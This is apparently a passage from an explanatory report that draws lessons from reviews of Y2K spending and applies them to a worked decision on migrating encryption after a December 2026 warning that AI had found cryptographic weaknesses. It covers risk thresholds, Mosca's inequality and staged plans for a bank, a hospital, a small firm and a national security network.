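The Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the risks of doing nothing had been "too dire to justify a lesser effort". The UK Government wrote two months later that the work and money had "paid off". Both were reviewing programmes they had promoted. Quiggin complained that Australia's official report on about A$12 billion of spending was only 17 pages long and did not try to compare costs with benefits.

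The independent verdicts are not entirely neutral either. Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K services, regards Y2K as a near miss in which hard work prevented the harm, though he accepts that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent. Quiggin had published sceptical newspaper articles in 1999. *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Mussington, 2002) described the debate as still open.

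On the evidence, owners of critical systems were right to test them for Y2K faults and repair what they found. The exhaustive search through low-risk devices is much harder to defend, especially after the tests of late 1999. Nobody has divided the total spending between these two kinds of work, so the share that was wasted is unknown.

Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who proposed fixing systems only after they failed would have gained little by being right and risked a lawsuit if anything broke down. Overspending carried almost no risk, because people could always credit a quiet new year to it.

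### Side benefits

Y2K work also had benefits that didn't depend on the threat. Many organisations listed their computer systems for the first time. The US Department of Defense had not known how many mission-critical systems it had. In Britain, every government department ended up with an inventory and an up-to-date continuity plan, and one customs region used what it learned to cut its local administrative systems by almost 60%.

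Few of these benefits have been given a monetary value. The UK Government lists about 80 benefits and lessons, mostly without figures, and much of the information came from the departments that ran the programme. MIT News' *Y2K readiness helped NYC on 9/11* reports a claim by New York University professor Rae Zimmerman that backup systems built for Y2K helped the city's computing recover after the attacks of September 2001. The claim is plausible, but establishing how much the backups helped would require a comparison with organisations that lacked them.

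Counting the full price of computers that were replaced early overstates the cost of Y2K. Suppose a hospital replaces £5 million of equipment after three years when it should have lasted five. The hospital would have bought new equipment two years later anyway, so Y2K cost it roughly the £2 million of useful life it threw away, less any benefit from having better machines sooner.

To do the Y2K work, organisations also gave outside contractors sudden access to sensitive systems, which the Senate committee considered a credible security risk.

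### How Y2K differs from an AI warning

| | Y2K | A typical AI warning | Consequence for a later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Known decades ahead | Unknown, or a wide range | The institution must choose a review date itself |
| Fault | In code that owners could inspect and test | In a model's abilities, or in flaws nobody has found yet | A list of faults will be incomplete |
| Adversary | None | Often attackers who choose targets and adapt | Fixing most flaws may not prevent most of the harm |
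| Remedy | Known, though laborious | Often partial or unknown | A quiet period is weaker evidence that the measures worked |

The biggest difference between Y2K and an AI threat is the adversary. A company that repaired 99% of its date faults could expect to avoid most of the trouble, because nobody was trying to exploit the rest. An attacker who needs only one way in will search for the 1% that the company missed. A year without an attack may also mean only that attackers were busy elsewhere, whereas the date change in 2000 affected every computer.

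Some AI threats resemble Y2K. A hospital can test a clinical AI system on past cases before using it, much as engineers tested for Y2K faults by setting computer clocks forward. The Y2K error in Down's syndrome screening is a good reason to test such a system for plausible wrong answers as well as crashes.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57%.

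Y2K also looked more dangerous at the time than it may in hindsight. In a Gallup poll on 28 December 1999, 70% of Americans thought major Y2K problems were likely in other countries.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking students to rate a doctor's decision to perform heart surgery that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision higher when they read that the patient survived than when they read that he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

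Outcome bias makes the Y2K spending look foolish, but it would have made even the most wasteful checks look wise if power stations had failed. A fair reviewer has to judge each decision by what people knew when they made it. In early 1998 they had good reason to fear that embedded chips would fail. By late 1999 they had test results, so continuing to check every device was a separate decision that needed its own justification.

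### Planning a fair review

A fair review starts before anyone knows the outcome. Stuart Umpleby describes several before-and-after studies of Y2K that researchers ran in 1999 and 2000 to learn from the uncertainty. An institution can do the same on a smaller scale by writing down in advance its reasons, its rough probabilities, the options it rejected and what would count as success. Whether staff can restore payments within four hours in a drill is a better measure of success than the absence of an attack, because the drill tests the defence, while the absence of an attack can be luck.

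The bank in the running example would record its 10% estimate for the described attack and the thresholds that led it to buy fundamentals and decline the targeted measure. Whether or not an attack comes within a year, the reviewer should ask whether 10% was a reasonable estimate and whether the costs behind the thresholds were accurate. The outcome alone doesn't prove that the fundamentals were a waste or that the bank should have bought the targeted measure.

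Staff should also log every fault they find, how serious it was, and what waiting for it to cause a failure would have cost. Suppose the bank spends $5 million checking 2,000 systems and finds 100 faults.

| Type of fault | Number | Cost of each if left until failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date on a printout | 80 | $1,000 | $80,000 |
| Interrupted internal work | 18 | $50,000 | $900,000 |
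| Halted payments | 2 | $4 million | $8 million |

The programme prevented about $9 million of losses, so it was worth its $5 million cost. But if the bank spent $1 million of the $5 million on its 200 payment systems, where it found both serious faults, the other $4 million prevented less than $1 million of losses. A reviewer who looked only at the total would have approved the whole programme, including the part that wasted money.

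Comparing units that acted with units that did not gives a second check. If a bank can't upgrade all its branches at once, it can upgrade low-risk branches in random order and compare failures at the upgraded branches with failures at those still waiting. Random order matters because managers who volunteer to go first may already run better systems. The bank shouldn't leave critical systems unprotected for the sake of the comparison.

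Only a record of many decisions can show whether an institution estimates probabilities well, so the bank should not lower its estimates after the first quiet year.

The reviewer should be someone who neither ran the programme nor campaigned against it. Quiggin also recommends officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus while the programme is still running, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once did with candidates for sainthood. A later reviewer could then see from that person's objections which doubts existed at the time and how the institution answered them.

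## A worked decision on the December 2026 encryption warning

The December 2026 encryption warning included no algorithm, date or likely victim, and the evidence behind it stayed secret. Institutions that rely on encryption still had to decide how quickly to replace their encryption.

### What was public by 6 December

On 2 December, the NSA told operators of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In a separate statement that day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA judged that the AI companies' discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption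 systems* (2026).

Britain's NCSC confirmed the discovery on 3 December but kept its timetable, under which organisations should migrate their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Martin reports that its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. NIST, which sets US civilian encryption standards, said the same day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon publish a faster schedule for retiring older ones. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no affected algorithm either.

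On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had separately found were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and set the first half of 2027 as the target for their own migration.

Other commentators had different amounts of information. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption. He also wrote "We're not doomed" (Kelley, 2026, *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm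 as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*). The fall is poor evidence about the weakness, since most traders had read the same vague statements as everyone else.

### The six steps in the NSA's advisory

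Public-key encryption has two main uses. Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key that they use to scramble their messages. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or a software update is genuine. An attacker who records traffic today and breaks the key exchange in 2032 can read the old messages, but a forged signature works only while some computers still accept the old signature method.

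The NSA's advisory covers both jobs. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) summarises its steps:

1. List where each system uses encryption, and which algorithms it uses.
2. Configure TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, to refuse weaker options.
3. Set up new certificate authorities, which vouch for the keys of websites and devices.
4. Reissue certificates and re-sign software.
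5. Update firmware, the software built into devices.
6. Decide what to do about equipment that nobody can fix, and monitor it closely.

Some of this work only requires changing settings, but most of it takes months or years. The R Street Institute argues that the steps are the same however urgent the threat is, and that "immediate" should mean starting at once, not finishing. An institution can therefore start its inventory without knowing what the AI companies found.

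Urgency can still change the order of work and the budget. If an attack on key exchange is close, a bank should protect its most sensitive connections before it finishes listing the rest. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, recommends starting with key exchange in any case.

### The confusion with Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new standards ML-KEM (for key exchange) and ML-DSA (for signatures). The papers describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. The NCSC said a practical version would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

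The secret discoveries concern older encryption. Whitehouse said they were "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice papers, and Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that the two were unrelated. Many readers still treated the two announcements as one. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the NSA's advisory as following from the lattice papers. A manager who believed this might have delayed migration, thinking that the replacement encryption was the weak part.

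The papers still matter a little for planning. Anthropic said they lowered its "long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Valsorda's *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) finds them reassuring, because AI companies had evidently attacked the new standards and this was their best result. Both views support cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that staff can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) makes it part of the migration.

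### Which algorithms the discoveries may affect

*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) acknowledges, despite its title, that no public paper describes the weakness. What follows is inferred from the wording of the NSA's advisory.

Valsorda concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. The advisory tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but its list omits RSA. It also flags pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves with groups of about 256 bits. Valsorda infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones.

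The list could simply be a routine reminder to remove unapproved algorithms. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance does not describe any of the flagged algorithms as broken, and that none of them is approved for national security systems anyway.

Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that the advisory allows 2,048-bit RSA on some older systems but makes no such exception for P-256, which NIST's tables rate as stronger. The innocent explanation fits this detail less well. The NSA may have made no exception because it knows of no equipment that supports P-256 but not P-384. Or P-256 may now be weaker than 2,048-bit RSA. Chrome and Mozilla have both announced moves away from P-256, which favours the second explanation. However, Google had endorsed the government's guidance, so its browser team may have acted on the same information as the NSA.

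Soghoian adds that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken". Cryptographers call a system broken if any attack on it is faster than the design allows, even if the attack needs too much computation to carry out. Citing the Financial Times, Wang (2026) writes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* that the discovery does not affect RSA, whereas Prince advised people to assume that it might.

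Valsorda's inference is probably right, but an institution should avoid steps that help only if it is. Hybrid key exchange is a safer choice because it combines an older elliptic-curve method with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. If someone finds a serious flaw in ML-KEM, the data still has whatever protection the elliptic curve has left.

### Judging the sources

The bank in the running example can start with the claim that a weakness exists. As explained earlier, the two companies' separate discoveries and costly early migration both support this claim. Cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The bank could reasonably put the chance that the weakness is real at 90% to 100%.

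It should not count every endorsement as a confirmation. Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the eight companies that backed the guidance, and Cloudflare had received a briefing. The advice to migrate is also weaker evidence than the claim behind it, because the agencies would have given that advice anyway. In 2023, CISA, the NSA and NIST had already urged organisations to start planning, so only the report of new discoveries was new.

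The silence of outside cryptographers is little help in judging how serious the attack is. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have sworn secrecy, so they would say nothing whether the attack was cheap or barely practical. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had stopped the AI companies' cryptography research and proposed a "first look" at any later findings. Such controls might keep criminals from getting attacks, but would also make it harder for outsiders to check the NSA's claims.

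### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for when to begin replacing encryption. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the migration takes, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. An institution should start now if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose the bank must keep its data secret for seven years and needs four years to migrate. If it starts now, it will send its last data under the old encryption in year 4, and that data must stay secret until year 11. The bank should therefore start now if it expects an attack within 11 years.

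If the attack arrives in year 9, an adversary who has recorded the bank's traffic can read data from years 2 to 4 that should still be secret. Each year of delay would expose another year of data. If the attack arrives in year 5, even data from the two years before the migration began is exposed, and the bank can't protect data that an adversary has already copied.

Signatures need a different version of the test, because a forger can't use an attack until it exists. For a device with a built-in key that nobody can change, *x* is the device's service life. A hospital that buys a scanner with a 12-year life and an old signing key will depend on that key until 2038. The NSA gives this reason for putting firmware and purchasing near the top of its list.

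Planners used to treat *z* as the time until someone builds a large quantum computer. Ma (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that AI, not a quantum computer, found the new weaknesses. If ordinary computers can exploit them, *z* depends on when an adversary discovers the method and has the resources to use it. Wang speculates that the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves since at least 2015, though nobody has published evidence of this. If one government could have found it that early, so could another, and *z* might already be zero for some attackers.

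Since nobody knows *z*, the bank can work with probabilities instead. If a relevant attacker has a 5% chance of gaining the ability each year, the chance of it happening within 11 years is 43%. At 1% a year, it is about 10%. Almost any institution can imagine an attack soon enough to satisfy the inequality, so a bank can use it as a reason to start but not to decide how much to spend.

### How a rushed migration fails

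A bank that tries to finish in a few months may get the steps in the wrong order. It needs a new certificate authority before it can issue new certificates, and has to keep the old certificates working while customers' devices still need them. The R Street Institute expects outages if organisations force new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of Y2K without the years of planning and testing that Y2K had.

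By September 2026, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that US federal buyers require, according to the R Street Institute, so a rush would also send every agency to the same few vendors.

An unfinished migration may also protect less than managers expect. Moving one connection to hybrid key exchange protects that connection at once. But if a computer accepts both new and old signatures, an attacker can forge an old one. Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when the system no longer trusts any vulnerable key. A bank that replaces 90% of its certificates in a hurry may take on most of the risk of an outage and still be open to forgery.

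Garrett gives an example in which the stronger algorithm could be the worse choice. Many computers keep their identity keys in a security chip, and most chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. RSA signatures are much slower, which matters if every connection needs one. The owner could instead keep a stronger key on the computer's disk, where an intruder could copy it. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from the chip would cost at most some tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the weaker key in the chip is safer than the stronger one on the disk. He can't tell whether it does, because nobody has published the cost of breaking P-256.

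### The bank's estimate and thresholds

The bank had planned to migrate by the end of 2030 anyway, so it should count only the extra cost of acting sooner. Suppose an attack on its encryption before then would cost it $100 million. All the figures for the bank are invented.

Beginning now costs an extra $0.5 million, mostly for earlier staff work, and prevents 60% of the loss by protecting the most exposed connections first. By the cost-loss rule, its threshold is 0.5/60, or 0.8%. Rushing to finish everything in 2027 costs another $10 million and brings a 20% chance of a $15 million outage, which adds $3 million on average. The rush prevents a further $30 million of losses, so its threshold is 13/30, or 43%.

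The bank then estimates the three probabilities that make up its risk:

| Claim | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness is real | 90% | 100% |
| If so, attackers use it before the end of 2030 | 20% | 60% |
| If they do, they harm this bank | 10% | 30% |
| All three | 1.8% | 18% |

Whitehouse's view that the threat will remain "the domain of national security" supports the lower figures. The higher figures allow for attacks becoming cheaper and other AI models finding the same weakness.

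The whole range is above 0.8% and below 43%, so the bank should begin now but should not pay for the rush. Even at 18%, the rush would be worth paying for only if an attack would cost the bank more than about $240 million. The bank doesn't need a better probability estimate for either decision, but it should check its estimate of the loss from an attack.

### Measures, stages and triggers

| Measure | Type | When the bank does it |
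|---|---|---|
| List its encryption, its suppliers and how long each kind of data must stay secret | Fundamentals | Now, within three months |
| Make algorithms easier to replace | Fundamentals | Now, whenever staff change a system |
| Add hybrid key exchange to internet-facing connections | Targeted, but cheap and reversible | Now, after a test on a few connections |
| Require post-quantum support in new equipment | Targeted, but cheap | In every new contract |
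| Replace certificates and signing keys | Targeted and slow | As suppliers become ready |
| Replace hardware early and finish in 2027 | Targeted and expensive | Only after a trigger |

Whitehouse expects listing data, assets and suppliers to bring wider security benefits, so the first measure would be worth much of its cost even without this threat. Where a supplier can't yet provide ML-DSA signatures, Valsorda suggests 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. The bank should use one only where necessary, since it will have to replace the same keys again later.

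The trigger for the last row could be a statement by a government agency, or by two independent teams of cryptographers, that criminals could afford to break an algorithm the bank still uses. Raising the bank's highest estimate from 18% to 43% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, and raising its lowest estimate to 43% would take a ratio of about 42. A published attack that others have reproduced might be that strong, but another rumour about P-256 would not.

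The plan also needs a condition for slowing down. If experts publish the method and show that it would cost billions of dollars per key, the bank can return to its original schedule for everything except long-lived secrets. It should review the plan when NIST publishes its new schedule or at the end of March 2027, whichever comes first.

### The internal alert and the record

The bank's staff will have read headlines about broken encryption. Its security department could send them a notice, the lowest level of alert:

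> This notice expires on 31 March 2027. Two AI companies have found weaknesses in some widely used encryption. We do not know which methods are weak or what an attack would cost. British officials see no immediate threat. We put the chance of serious harm to the bank by the end of 2030 at 2% to 18%. By 31 January, system owners must send us a list of the encryption they use. They must not replace certificates or switch off connections without our approval. Customers do not need to do anything.

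The notice doesn't use the word "broken" because most staff would take it to mean that anyone can read their messages. It also leaves out P-256, since nobody in authority has named it. The engineers who do the work need to know about Valsorda's inference, and the bank can send it to them separately with the reasons for and against it.

The bank should record which of its choices depend on official statements and which depend on inference. It began the inventory because of what the agencies and companies said, but if it moves some certificates from P-256 to P-384 before ML-DSA is ready, that choice depends on Valsorda's reading. If the discovery turns out to concern something else, a reviewer will then know which choices to reconsider.

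### Answers for four institutions

The periods below are illustrative, except for the 20 years for a national security network. The NSA once estimated that new cryptography can take at least 20 years to reach every national security system, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

| Institution | Years data must stay secret | Years to migrate | Start now if an attack is likely within |
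|---|---|---|---|
| National security network | 25 | 20 | 45 years |
| Bank | 7 | 4 | 11 years |
| Hospital | 50 | 8 | 58 years |
| Small firm | 2 | 1 | 3 years |

Operators of a national security network should start every step now and pay to finish the most sensitive parts early. Their adversaries are foreign governments, which have the money for an expensive attack and the patience to store traffic for decades. Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022) shows that the NSA was already planning a long transition four years before the warning. Otto reports that from 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. That rule stops the problem from growing while operators upgrade the old equipment. If they can't update a sensitive link, they can add a second layer of encryption around it or stop sending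 secrets over it.

The bank should begin now and finish in stages. It should first protect connections that carry long-lived data, and spend the extra $10 million only if the trigger for that spending occurs.

A hospital has the longest secrecy period in the table, because some records can harm patients for the rest of their lives if exposed. It should begin now too, but it doesn't need the largest budget. It can start with connections that carry patient data over the internet, since outsiders can record those most easily, and ask its software suppliers when they will support hybrid key exchange. It should require post-quantum signatures in every contract for new scanners and pumps. Replacing working devices early would be a mistake on the present evidence, because the money could pay for nurses or backups and a failed update could interrupt treatment. The hospital can instead limit which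 computers may send updates to its devices, which also protects against attackers who steal a signing key rather than forge a signature.

A small firm should turn on automatic updates, replace any device that no longer receives them, and ask its cloud provider about its migration plans. It has little reason to hire a cryptography consultant. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, Whitehouse told journalists, and people who use reputable services and updated devices "will automatically get the uplift". But a small firm that makes medical devices or signs software for other companies should plan its migration as the bank does, because a forged signature could harm its customers.

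### Why the NSA and the NCSC gave different advice

The NSA wrote its notice for operators of the most sensitive American networks, while the NCSC advises every kind of organisation in Britain. If both agencies put the chance of a serious attack at 5%, a military network with a threshold of 1% should hurry, but a furniture shop with a threshold of 20% should not.

The gap was also smaller than the headlines suggested. The NCSC called for "urgent action" in line with its existing timelines. Otto reports that its chief executive, Richard Horne, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but advised "a measured approach" for most others. The American deadlines are fairly similar. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order in June required the most important systems to switch key exchange by 2030 and signatures by 2031, with 2035 as the final date for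 agencies.

The official reassurances differed in wording. The US agencies denied a threat that was both "immediate and widespread", which doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few targets. Valsorda suggests that the attack might be barely practical and affordable to only a few organisations. Whitehouse denied any immediate threat. Outsiders can't tell whether the NCSC had received everything the NSA knew.

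It is still odd that the new threat left the timetable unchanged. If the end of 2030 was the right deadline before the discovery, a greater danger should have brought it forward, unless organisations could not migrate any faster. The shortage of certified products makes that explanation plausible. The NCSC may also have worried that a new date would weaken confidence in the old one, since Whitehouse complained that some organisations already treated the deadlines as optional. The NCSC could have helped banks that operate in both countries by adding a sentence to explain which reason applied.

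### Disclosures that would change the answers

| If experts confirm that | National security network | Bank | Hospital | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a P-256 key costs thousands of dollars | Stop using vulnerable links for secrets at once | Pay for the rush | Disconnect devices that accept forged updates | Install updates the same day |
| It costs billions of dollars | Continue, since governments could still pay | Return to the 2030 plan for most systems | Keep the purchasing rule and slow the rest | No change |
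| The attack also works on RSA | Stop using RSA as a stopgap | Move certificates straight to ML-DSA | Press suppliers for dates | No change |
| ML-KEM has a practical flaw | Add a further layer of encryption | Keep hybrids and prepare to replace ML-KEM | Delay large purchases if it can | No change |

The cost of breaking one key would be the most useful figure to publish. The bank could use it to judge whether criminals are a realistic threat, and it would settle Garrett's question about security chips. Attackers already know that a method exists, and a rough range would reveal little about how it works, though the government might object that a low figure would encourage them to search for it. If even a range is too sensitive, the agencies could tell banks and hospitals privately whether criminals will probably be able to afford the attack before 2030.
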